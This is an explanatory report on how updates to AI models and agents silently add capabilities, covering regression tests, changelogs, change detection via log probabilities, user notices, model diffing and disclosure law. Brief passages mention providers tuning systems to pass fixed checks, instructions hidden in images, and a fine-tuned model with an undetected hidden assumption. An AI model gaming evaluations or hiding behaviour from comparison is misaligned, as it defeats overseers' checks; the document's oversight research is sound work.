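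Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. The models' database and login code stayed stable, but their structured output varied a lot. Some models returned empty results for a task that an older model had completed, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change, but replies to identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, so chance could explain the failure.

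Tests can block an update only if the developer chooses whether to install it. If the provider changes the model behind an alias, tests can at best reveal the change afterwards. Choosing tests in advance is also hard. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single warning sign works for every update, so developers can't safely test only the requests that look most likely to go wrong.

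Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for comparing two versions of a system:

D = Pr[g(x) ≠ g′(x)]

Here x is a request from normal use, g(x) is the type of outcome the old version produces, and g′(x) is the type the new version produces. The type might be an answer, a refusal, a handoff to a person or the authorization of an action. D is the probability that the two types differ. If an update changes the type of outcome for 12 of 1,000 test requests, D is about 0.012, and the developers have 12 requests to inspect.

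This statistic, D, suits added capabilities better than the compatibility score from Bansal and colleagues, which counts only what got worse. D counts every change of outcome, so it could flag an assistant that used to answer with a list and now authorizes payments. It can't detect a change within one type of outcome, such as a payment to a different account, and Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness separately. They have not tried D on real updates.

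### How a suite can pass while the risk grows

Developers usually build a regression suite from tasks that the old version could do, because a test that always fails can't warn them that something has broken. If the suite contains only such tasks, it covers none of the capabilities that an update adds, however many tests the developers write, because added capabilities are things the old version couldn't do.

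Tursio's suite was of this kind, since the old model passed all of it. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that such tests protect only the current workload. They built a second set of 110 questions, including some that the software had previously failed. Questions like these could reveal a new ability, although the company wanted them to make the next migration easier.

A familiar request can also have a new side effect. The bookkeeper's instruction would be in any sensible suite, and whether the suite reveals the change depends on what the test includes and what it records:

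| Test of "deal with the invoices" | Old version | New version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment page; checks the list | Correct list | Correct list | Pass |
| Copy of the payment page; checks the list | Correct list, no payment | Correct list, every bill paid | Pass |
| Copy of the payment page; records every action | No payment | Every bill paid | Change found |

The first design is natural for an assistant that makes lists, because a developer has little reason to build a copy of a payment page for an assistant that can't use one. D has the same weakness. It is zero in the first design because the new version never gets a chance to pay.

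Abbas and colleagues advise testing each update on a fresh set of requests as well as the permanent one. This helps if the fresh set is large enough. If the new behavior appears in one request out of 200, a random sample of 25 requests has an 88% chance of missing it (0.995 to the 25th power), while a sample of 600 has about a 5% chance. But requests taken from past use will include few that ask for things the old version couldn't do, because users tend to stop asking for what doesn't work.

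A more direct approach is to keep some tests that the old version fails. Some testing tools for ordinary software let developers mark a test as an expected failure and alert them if it passes. A developer could do the same for an agent, with one test for each powerful action that the agent is permitted to take but has never managed to complete. The agent would attempt the action on a copy of the real system, and if it succeeded, the developer would know that it no longer had that limit.

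Chishti and colleagues' contracts could include such tests, but the researchers say they based their own prompts on failures they anticipated. Developers would likewise have to anticipate which limits they rely on, and Hyrum's law suggests they don't know all of them.

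## Do version names and changelogs reveal what was added?

Developers who have no test for a new ability might still read about it. Providers give each release a version name, and most keep a *changelog*, a dated list of changes. Both practices come from ordinary software, where developers use them mainly to warn one another about things that will break.

### What a version number promises

GitHub cofounder Tom Preston-Werner wrote the original rules for semantic versioning. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* requires a library's developers to first declare its *public API*, the functions that other programs may rely on. Each version then has three numbers, of which the first goes up for a breaking change, the second for an addition that breaks nothing, and the third for a bug fix. Developers must never alter a released version, so even a small correction needs a new number.

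The middle number therefore shows that something was added, but the rules treat additions as safe. In the specification's example, a library called Firetruck needs a function that first appeared in version 3.1.0 of another library, Ladder. Firetruck's developers can accept any version of Ladder from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0, so later additions can arrive without anyone reviewing them. This works well for a library because a new function does nothing until a program calls it. It is riskier when the caller is an agent that reads the current list of tools and may use any of them.

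Desktop Commander's new choice of shell arrived in version 0.1.35. Under semantic versioning, a leading zero means that the software is in early development and anything may change at any time, so users could not have learned about the new choice from the version number.

Model names look like version numbers but guarantee less about compatibility. Semantic versioning tracks changes to a documented public API, and no document can list everything a model might write. Even the parts that providers do document don't follow the convention. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list five ways in which code written for Claude Sonnet 5 can break on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which replaced it in September 2026. Under semantic versioning, any one of them would have required the name Sonnet 6. Sometimes the number doesn't change at all. When Anthropic released a much-improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet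 under the same name, many developers began calling it Claude 3.6 for clarity, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*.

A numbered name can also start pointing to a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later it deprecated the model and began sending all requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The redirect keeps programs running, which helps the many developers who, as Kim found, change models only after the old one has shut down. But it also gave a new model to developers who had chosen a specific number instead of a "latest" alias, with no failed request to alert them.

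### Ten models behind one name

The name `deepseek-chat`, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example of an alias. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records ten releases under that name in less than nineteen months:

| Date | Model behind the name | Main improvements listed |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | Following instructions, producing valid structured output |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | Reasoning, role-playing |
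| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 | Coding, writing, following instructions |
| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Math, coding, writing |
| December 26, 2024 | V3 | None; link to an announcement |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | Reasoning, web design, Chinese writing, tool calls |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | Tool use, agent tasks |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English, better agents |
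| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | None; link to a longer document |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | None; link to a longer document |

DeepSeek gave a version and a date for each of these updates. A developer who read the log would have known when the model changed, but would have had more trouble working out what new things it could do. In the March 2025 entry, DeepSeek reported that the model's score on a set of competition math problems had risen from 39.6 to 59.4, but it mentioned the improvement in tool calls in only one line, without a figure. That line probably mattered more than the math score to someone whose agent had been garbling its tool calls.

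A list of models also leaves out changes to the system around them. DeepSeek first let developers connect tools through its API on July 25, 2024, between the second and third releases in the table. That addition was fairly safe because the model could use only the tools a developer supplied.

DeepSeek scheduled the old name for retirement in July 2026 and offered `deepseek-v4-flash` as a replacement. On July 31 it put a retrained model behind the new name, even though that name looks like it refers to a fixed version. On September 10 the company retired V4 Flash and, "for compatibility," temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash. The new model can understand images, whereas V4 Flash had ignored the pictures in benchmark questions. If a developer's program passes along whatever customers attach to their messages, the model might now read the pictures, including any instructions hidden in them.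 DeepSeek disclosed the rerouting and the new ability in the same entry, but the developer would have to connect them.

### How nine providers score

Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 paper on silent updates includes a broader comparison, the Silent Updates Scorecard. They asked 29 questions about nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The providers averaged 16.4 of 37 points (44.4%), ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

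| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Documents a name that developers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a map from aliases to current snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| States which snapshot its chatbot is running | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

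Providers record launches and price changes more consistently than changes to existing models, but people with outdated expectations have a greater need for records of changes to existing models. Developers usually decide when to switch to a model launched under a new name and have a reason to read about it, whereas a change to an existing model reaches them without their choosing it.

The last row matters because safety reports are often the most detailed public account of what a model can do. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers a snapshot called `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report does not connect the dated snapshot to the tested systems, so someone who reads that a model failed at a dangerous task can't be sure the result applies to the system they are using.

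Anthropic came closest, because it names the snapshot it tested. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Customers also have to trust that the API serves the named snapshot. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports the same gap in the public documentation of 13 providers. The gap seems technically possible to close, because Replicate, which runs other developers' models, labels each deployment with a fingerprint computed from its contents. An evaluator can later use the fingerprint to check that the same version is running.

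One person scored the providers. The second author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently. Abraham and Bucknall used only public documents and ordinary API access, so a low score is evidence of poor disclosure and doesn't show that a provider made secret changes. Some scores may be out of date. Only Mistral got credit for including chatbot updates in its developer changelog, but DeepSeek also stated in three entries between July and October 2026 whether the models in its app and website had changed.

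None of the 29 questions is directly about whether a reader could learn what new things an updated system can do. A provider could score well by naming and dating every change, even if it described the new abilities poorly.

### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can look for changes that providers don't announce. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to do this. A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token it knows, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. These numbers can shift even when the model's words stay the same. The test has four steps:

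1. Send the model the letter "x", ask for a single token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat this to collect one sample of readings, and collect a second sample later.
3. Average the readings for each token in each sample, and calculate how far the averages have moved: S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|. Here n is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i.
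4. Shuffle all the readings into two random groups, calculate S again, and repeat many times. If the shuffled groups rarely produce an S as large as the real one, the system has probably changed.

In an invented example with three tokens, the averages move from −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0 to −0.9, −1.2 and −3.4. Each moves by 0.4, so S is 0.4. Whether that is large depends on the S values from the shuffled groups. The readings fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, because the provider processes requests in batches, which slightly affects the arithmetic, and may send successive requests to different chips.

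The researchers tried the test on 290 altered versions of five small *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. The test could detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly giving it 100 algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 *endpoints*, each one model served by one provider, every hour for more than four months. They could not know when a change had happened, so they counted only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so the number of separate changes may be slightly lower.

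Public weights do not guarantee that an open-weight model will be stable, because each company that hosts it decides how to run it. The sample explains only part of the imbalance, since OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which are best known for closed models, accounted for about a quarter of the monitoring time but only three of the changes. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, though their strict threshold could have missed smaller ones. When they asked some of the providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

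An alarm from this test shows that something has changed, but not what. A better model, a less precise copy of the same model or a new set of chips could each trigger it. In one case, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attributed to a superficial change in how the system converts text to tokens. The size of S doesn't help much either, because how a model continues the letter "x" doesn't indicate whether it can, for example, pay an invoice.

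The test can also miss an added capability. If a provider gives its chat app a payment tool, the model's first token after "x" may stay the same when a researcher queries it through the API. Many systems can't be monitored this way because the test needs log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many providers' models, only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach returned them.

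An alarm is still a good reason for developers to rerun their own tests, including the ones they expect the model to fail. Providers' contracts may restrict outside researchers who want to publish what an update added. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, Cohere explicitly and the other five through clauses about competing products that could plausibly cover it. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and the press reported that benchmarking was among the concerns.

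### What current entries tell a reader

To judge whether an old permission is still safe, a user needs to know what new things the system can do, what data it can use to do them, and whether the new ability is on by default. Eight changelog entries from 2026 illustrate how much the answers vary, but are too few to show what is typical. The Claude entries come from the platform notes and from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for its apps, the Gemini entries from Google, and the entry on Daybreak, a security service, from OpenAI.

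| Entry | What can it newly do? | With what data? | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: write tools for Microsoft 365 (July 7) | Send email, manage calendars, create and update files | Mailboxes, calendars, OneDrive and SharePoint | No; administrators must consent and enable it |
| Claude: dynamic workflows (October 9) | Write and run programs that coordinate many agents | Not stated | No; developers must enable it |
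| Daybreak access tiers (August 7) | Help turn security findings into validated fixes | Work that has explicit authorization | No; approved defenders only |
| Gemini: agentic video understanding (September 1) | Choose which frames, audio or transcripts to examine | Videos | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash: computer use (June 24) | Operate browsers, phones and desktop computers | Not stated | Not stated |
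| Claude: Cowork in every conversation (September 16) | Take on bigger tasks from any chat | Existing projects and connected services | Apparently, as the rollout reaches each user |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 24) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 13) | Not stated beyond broad areas such as coding and math | Not stated | Not stated |

The Microsoft 365 entry is a good model for other entries. An administrator who reads it knows that Claude could already search these services and can now change things in them, that Teams remains read-only, and that the new tools are off until somebody turns them on.

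Seventeen days later, Anthropic introduced Opus 5 as "a thoughtful and proactive model" and compared its intelligence and price with those of another Claude model. Readers who remember the company's earlier warning about telling agents to "take initiative" might wonder what "proactive" means for an agent with broad permissions. The entry links to a blog post where they could find out more, but the entry itself gives them no reason to review an agent's permissions.

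This difference probably reflects how the abilities came about. A company can list what a tool does because it designed the tool to do those things, but a model improves at many tasks through training, and nobody has a complete list of what it has become able to do. So entries are likely to be vaguest when the model gets better and the tools stay the same. Checks on tool definitions can't detect that kind of change either. If the bookkeeper's provider had published an entry on Tuesday, the provider might well have promised "better performance on office tasks" without mentioning payments.

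The change in the Cowork entry is closer to the bookkeeper's. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for longer jobs, and the update made its abilities available in ordinary conversations and carried over users' connected services. Someone who connected a service to Claude for quick questions may now be using that connection with an agent that takes on much larger tasks. Anthropic doesn't state in the entry whether any existing connection lets Claude do more than before.

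A company can state a default in one sentence, even for a new model. In its GPT-6 Astra launch announcement, quoted by 9to5Mac, OpenAI told enterprise customers that access was off by default and that administrators could enable it.

Providers describe what an update breaks much more precisely than what it adds. Anthropic specified in the platform notes for Sonnet 5.5 which settings would fail and which would return an error. In the notes for its apps, it called the same model a faster, cheaper complement to Opus 5.5. Providers have good reason to focus on describing breakage, since customers complain when their programs stop working but can't complain about an ability they haven't noticed.

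A changelog entry may also be dated later than the change it describes. On October 20, 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its agent services had followed customers' web-search setting since October 6 and their lists of permitted sites since October 14. Unless Anthropic had announced these changes elsewhere, users had no notice of them for up to two weeks. The delay was unlikely to put anyone in danger because the changes made the agents more restricted. But if a provider reported an added capability equally late, users could encounter it before they were told about it.

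In October 2026, Anthropic added fields to its API that show whether each model accepts certain tools, including web search and code execution. A developer's program could check these fields before switching models and stop if a new tool appeared. This would catch some changes to the system around a model, but it would not have helped the bookkeeper, whose old assistant already had access to the payment form but couldn't complete it.

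## Does telling users about new capabilities work?

A bookkeeper is unlikely to read a developer's changelog or query an API for a list of supported tools, so the provider has to tell them about a new ability in some other way. Microsoft's *Guideline 18* for designing AI products is to inform users when a system "adds or updates its capabilities", so that they can adjust their expectations. Its example is a fitness tracker that at first worked poorly on hills and stairs. An owner who hears that it has improved can start to trust it there.

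*Capability disclosure* means telling users or developers what a system can do after an update that it couldn't do before. A fitness tracker owner who misses such a notice loses only a benefit, but someone whose agent still has permissions granted before the update may miss a warning. Microsoft says an update can improve a system overall while making it worse in some areas, so a truthful notice that the system is "now more accurate" can mislead people who work in those areas.

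### Telling people and showing them

An experiment in *Assessing Policy Updates* suggests that what a provider shows its users matters a great deal. The 280 participants helped improve an agent that played a simple grid game. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every move. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected the moves they disagreed with. From a small set of pre-trained agents, the software then chose the one that best matched all the corrections so far and presented it as the update. The researchers warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse.

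What people saw next depended on their group:

- 69 people read a text notice about the update.
- 62 watched the old and new versions side by side on the familiar board, where they had just made their corrections.
- 76 watched both versions on a board chosen at random.
- 73 watched both versions on the board where their scores differed most.

The people who saw a demonstration could then accept or reject the update. Their choice counted as correct if they picked the version with the higher average score across 18 boards. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the familiar board.

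The 42.0% is below the 50% expected from guessing. The familiar board was probably misleading because the corrections came from it, so an update could improve the agent there and harm it elsewhere. In the notice-only group, 74% of updates helped on the familiar board but only 65% helped on average. Watching the familiar board was still useful for recognizing improvements. When an update was an improvement, people who had watched that board were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who had seen the biggest difference.

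Participants did not notice which demonstration helped them more. They were about equally satisfied with both, and rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A company that chose its notices by asking users which they liked might well pick a less effective one.

The experiment provides less evidence about plain text notices because the notice-only group could not refuse an update. Its results show how often updates helped, not how well people judge an update after reading a one-sentence notice. These participants had the weakest agents, averaging 8.11 points against 9.77 for the group that saw the biggest difference, but being unable to reject bad updates could alone explain the gap.

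A grid game is also very different from office work, and the participants were judging whether a familiar task had gone better or worse, not spotting a new kind of action. Still, the result is a useful guide to what a demonstration should include. The bookkeeper's demonstration, like a regression test, would need a copy of the payment page, because without one the old and new assistants would look identical.

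### Do people read notices at all?

*Supporting Privacy-Conscious App Update Decisions with User Reviews* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2015) tested update notices in conditions closer to ordinary life than an experiment in which participants are paid to look at what is in front of them. The researchers asked people to install an Android app that supposedly measured how much power the game Candy Crush Saga used. About 12 hours later, the app began to show fake update notices for either Candy Crush or Google Maps. Some notices listed a new permission, such as use of the camera. Others showed a negative review from a user who described what the update could now do, such as take pictures.

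Among people who saw the permission notice, 26.5% refused the update, compared with 47.3% of those who saw the review. Refusal rates also varied by app, rising from 37.5% with the notice to 63% with the review for Candy Crush, and from 15.4% to 31.6% for Google Maps, which people trusted more. Tian and colleagues timed some participants, who spent a median of 5 seconds on the Candy Crush notice and 13 seconds on the review. One participant who saw the notice thought the update was *removing* access to the camera.

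This suggests that a notice should state the consequence in plain words. But a review also conveys someone's disapproval, as well as explaining what the update does. Twelve participants said the review had helped them see the privacy problem, but seven said they did not want something other people disliked. A provider can copy the plain words but is unlikely to write a bad review of its own product. Only 96 of the 194 people who had downloaded the app finished the study, and the timings come from 27 of them.

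A survey in the same paper shows why people need to hear about added access before an update. Of 300 Android users, 128 said they had regretted an update. Bugs and worse functionality accounted for 82 of those cases, while new access to information accounted for only 11. People may mind bugs more, but added access is also harder to notice.

Release notes are easier to ignore than a notice that users must answer. Yang, Hassan and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Release Notes Patterns of Popular Apps*, cite a Reddit survey in which 83.6% of 372 people said they read release notes. That figure is surely too high for the general public, because people who don't read release notes are unlikely to answer a survey about them. Yang and colleagues also examined three years of notes from popular free apps in Google's store and found that the developers of 59% of the apps tended to reuse old notes.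 The typical app had a new release about every three weeks. Someone who sees "bug fixes and improvements" each time has good reason to stop reading, and will then miss a note about an important change. One app reviewer complained that a developer had left a new fingerprint login out of the notes and hidden it in the options.

These studies are several years old and cover phone apps, most of which do far less than an AI agent. Still, they suggest that providers should send few notices and begin each one with what the software will now do.

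### What a useful notice contains

Google's June 2025 email about Gemini failed partly because it left out information users needed. According to Android Authority, Google told users they could turn off the new phone and messaging features on a settings page but didn't explain how, and the email's link reportedly led to a general privacy page.

The email also seems to have done little to explain that the Gemini Apps Activity setting now worked differently. 9to5Google reported that before the change, turning the setting off blocked these features altogether. Some people may have turned it off for that reason.

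Notices also need to state what happens if the user does nothing. Users could easily get this wrong with ChatGPT's memory feature. OpenAI's documentation describes memories as details that users have asked ChatGPT to remember, but also explains that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. A person who read only the first part would expect ChatGPT to save nothing unless they asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 96% of the memories in its sample had been saved without any detectable command from the user. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one participant was unsure whether their assistant had a memory at all.

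A useful notice therefore covers

- the new action, with the version and the date it starts;
- the data and permissions the system will use for it;
- whether it is on by default;
- which old instruction, setting or habit the user should reconsider;
- and how to turn it off.

For the bookkeeper, it might look like this:

> From Tuesday, March 10, your assistant (version 5.2) can pay bills in your accounting software. Earlier versions could list invoices but rarely managed to pay them. It will use the invoices in your inbox and the payment permission you gave it last year. Because of your standing instruction to "deal with the invoices that come in each week," it may now pay invoices before you have checked them. Payments are on by default. You can turn them off in Settings, under Actions, and the assistant will still list your invoices.

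The third paragraph is the most valuable and the hardest to write, because the provider has to connect a general improvement to one customer's permissions and instructions. The provider could do this automatically, since its system stores both. It could then send the notice only to customers whose assistant can reach a payment page, to avoid adding to the approval fatigue that makes people click through prompts.

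A notice like this should leave out changes of style. If it also announced a friendlier tone and faster replies, payments might not be mentioned until the fourth bullet point. Removed abilities should have their own notice, since the customer has to respond to them differently.

The notice would be safer if one sentence were changed to say that payments stay off until the bookkeeper turns them on. Not reading the notice would then only delay the bookkeeper's use of the new feature.

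### What the provider doesn't know

The company can send the notice only if somebody there knows the assistant can now pay bills, and they may not know if the model just got better at filling in forms. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, says that how models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers."

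Test scores are of limited help because most of what has changed doesn't show up in an average. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave pairs of successive models 2,000 exam questions from many subjects and asked each question ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. Over half the questions were too easy or too hard to show much. Among the rest, the new model was reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%. In Qwen, a Chinese family of models, the new model scored 2.8 points higher overall, but it improved on 47% of such questions and got worse on 39%. Llama got worse at physics, and Qwen at law. Asking each question only once, as many tests do, missed 42% of the questions where the model had reliably changed.

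Researchers have also tried to have one model search for another's abilities. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, repeated four steps:

1. A "scientist" model looks at a sample of the tasks found so far and invents a new one, with instructions and a way to score the answer.
2. It discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones.
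3. The "subject" model attempts the task several times.
4. The software records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple edits to a sentence in order. People who reviewed the tasks judged 92.2% of them clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, though less so on the hardest tasks. Scoring errors on hard tasks matter because an added capability is likely to appear on tasks that were too hard for the old model.

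After 5,000 rounds of searching, about 20% of the proposed tasks were still new, so even this long list was incomplete. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a stronger one presumably has more abilities to list.

A list of what a model can do may include abilities it had before the update. To identify what the update added, a provider would also have to give the same tasks to the old version. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they ran all 1,330 tasks on a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, and compared the results.

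Another approach, *model diffing*, starts from the differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 real user requests to two models. In one of the methods they tested, another language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a claim such as "the new version uses more tables." The researchers then checked each claim on 500 fresh requests with two measures:

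frequency = (cases where the difference appears) ÷ (all cases)

accuracy = (cases where the claim names the right model) ÷ (cases where the difference appears)

A claim's accuracy and frequency can differ widely. In a comparison of a model with a copy trained to give risky financial advice, the claim that the copy gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 requests in 500. A developer who looked only at common differences would have missed the harmful advice.

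The methods detected changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Users would probably have noticed these changes of style anyway. In a harder test, the researchers used a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman, and neither of the methods they compared detected this. The model never stated the assumption in its answers, and Kempf and colleagues point out that comparing outputs can't reveal behavior that doesn't appear in them.

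The same limit applies to most added capabilities, because people seldom ask for what the old version couldn't do. To find new actions, a provider has to choose requests likely to prompt them and give the model the same tools that customers' agents have.

Failures in such tests need careful wording too. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that a model can score badly because of an incidental obstacle in the test rather than a lack of ability. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI and hacking, recommends that providers publish capability as a lower bound and explain how they tested it. A provider might write that an assistant completed 12 of 100 payments using a web browser and the standard instructions, and may do better in other conditions. This is less reassuring than announcing that the assistant "cannot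 reliably make payments," but it gives a customer a reason to remove a permission before the next update.

### When should a change require disclosure?

If providers decide for themselves which changes are worth mentioning, they will sometimes decide badly. Abraham and Bucknall, whose scorecard found disclosure weak across the industry, propose three triggers to replace vague terms such as "material change":

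| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the system refuses, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part around the model, such as its system prompt, tools, routing or filters | Log the change publicly within a set time |

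"Drift" here refers to the system's behavior, while expectation drift is the gap between that behavior and what users expect.

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because a provider knows without testing when it has added a tool. It would have covered a new payment tool, but not the bookkeeper's update if only the model's weights changed. The capability trigger might have caught that update, but paying invoices is not dangerous in the sense safety evaluators usually mean, and the small gains at each step that made payments possible might barely change a benchmark score. Even if the provider had noticed those gains, the trigger would have required a new evaluation, which the bookkeeper might never see.

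*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI website, makes a simpler proposal that has the same problem. It recommends a full risk assessment when an update expands capabilities, adds features or brings a model to a new platform, and a simplified assessment or none for minor performance improvements. The bookkeeper's update might well have counted as a minor improvement. The first category is also very large. The article classifies 143 updates from five companies between October 2023 and January 2025 and finds that 61.1% could increase systemic risk. If most updates call for a full assessment, companies will have a strong incentive to describe their updates as minor.

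Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider could game any threshold by tuning its system to stay steady on the official prompts while it changes elsewhere. They suggest changing the tests regularly, or giving trusted outsiders tests that providers can't see, but concede that neither would solve the problem completely. Results can also mislead when a provider doesn't intend to cheat, because fixed public tests can end up in a model's training data, as *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) notes. The paper recommends adding fresh test material alongside the old.

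A provider could also split a large change into several small ones that each fall below the threshold. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one the provider disclosed instead of with the previous version.

### What the law requires

Several laws already require companies to report changes to AI products, but most of these reports go to someone other than the user.

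| Law | What sets off the duty | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation must stay up to date | Companies that build on the model; the EU's AI Office on request |
| EU code of practice, most capable models | A material change that undermines the company's risk assessment | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |
| EU Digital Content Directive, Article 19 | A change beyond what keeps the service as promised | The consumer |
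| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone who reads the developer's website |
| US FDA change-control plans | A change to a medical device under an approved plan | The FDA in advance; users through the device's labeling |

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and to keep that information current. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the think tank BISI. If the bookkeeper's assistant came from a company that had licensed the model, that company would be entitled to the information, but these rules would not require it to pass the information on. The Act's duties for high-risk systems include giving instructions to the organizations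 that use them, but those duties do not apply yet, and an ordinary bookkeeping assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their risk report when a model's capabilities change enough to undermine it. If the change is deliberate, they agree to update the report before releasing it. The code's examples include further training, but also changes that leave the model's weights alone, such as access to more tools or more computing power per answer. But the report covers large-scale dangers and goes to the AI Office, and companies publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce those dangers.

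Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, a consumer law from 2019, comes closest to requiring a capability notice. It covers services used over a period of time, including many that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money. A company may change such a service beyond what is needed to keep it as promised only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company informs the consumer clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service more than slightly, the company must also give reasonable advance notice. The consumer can then usually cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version.

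So the directive gives people advance warning when they lose something. If a company considers a new ability a pure benefit, it has to explain the change clearly but not beforehand. An explanation after the update may come too late if an agent still has permissions it received before the update. The directive also protects only consumers, so it would not have applied to the bookkeeper, who was working for a firm.

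California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must describe the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the kinds of output it produces. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require a comparison with the previous version, so readers would have to work out what was new. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may help the state respond but does not correct customers' expectations.

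The manufacturer of an AI medical device can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan that describes future changes to the device, how the company will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance also recommends updating the device's labeling so that users know what has changed. In a hospital, however, the person who receives the new labeling may not be the doctor who relies on the device.

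Under such a plan, a surprising new ability is a reason to stop and apply again. A program that looks for strokes in brain scans can't start recommending drugs just because an update made it good at that. This works because the device has one intended use, which the manufacturer can describe in advance. The provider of a general-purpose assistant has no comparable list of permitted changes, and customers often buy the assistant because it can do things nobody has listed.

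## What can a staged rollout catch, and what does it miss?

In a *staged rollout*, a provider releases an update to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. The provider can do this even if it can't list everything the new version can do. A bad update harms fewer people this way, and the provider can withdraw it before most customers see it.

Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a system for doing this at Uber, the ride-hailing company. With the staff testing that often comes first, a rollout looks like this:

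1. Employees use the new version in their own work.
2. The provider turns it on for a random 1% of users. Another random 1%, the *control group*, keeps the old version.
3. Software compares the two groups on measures chosen in advance, such as how many sessions crash or how many logins succeed.
4. If the new version is worse by more than a set threshold, the software alerts the developers. They can then turn the update off for everyone, which is called a *rollback*.
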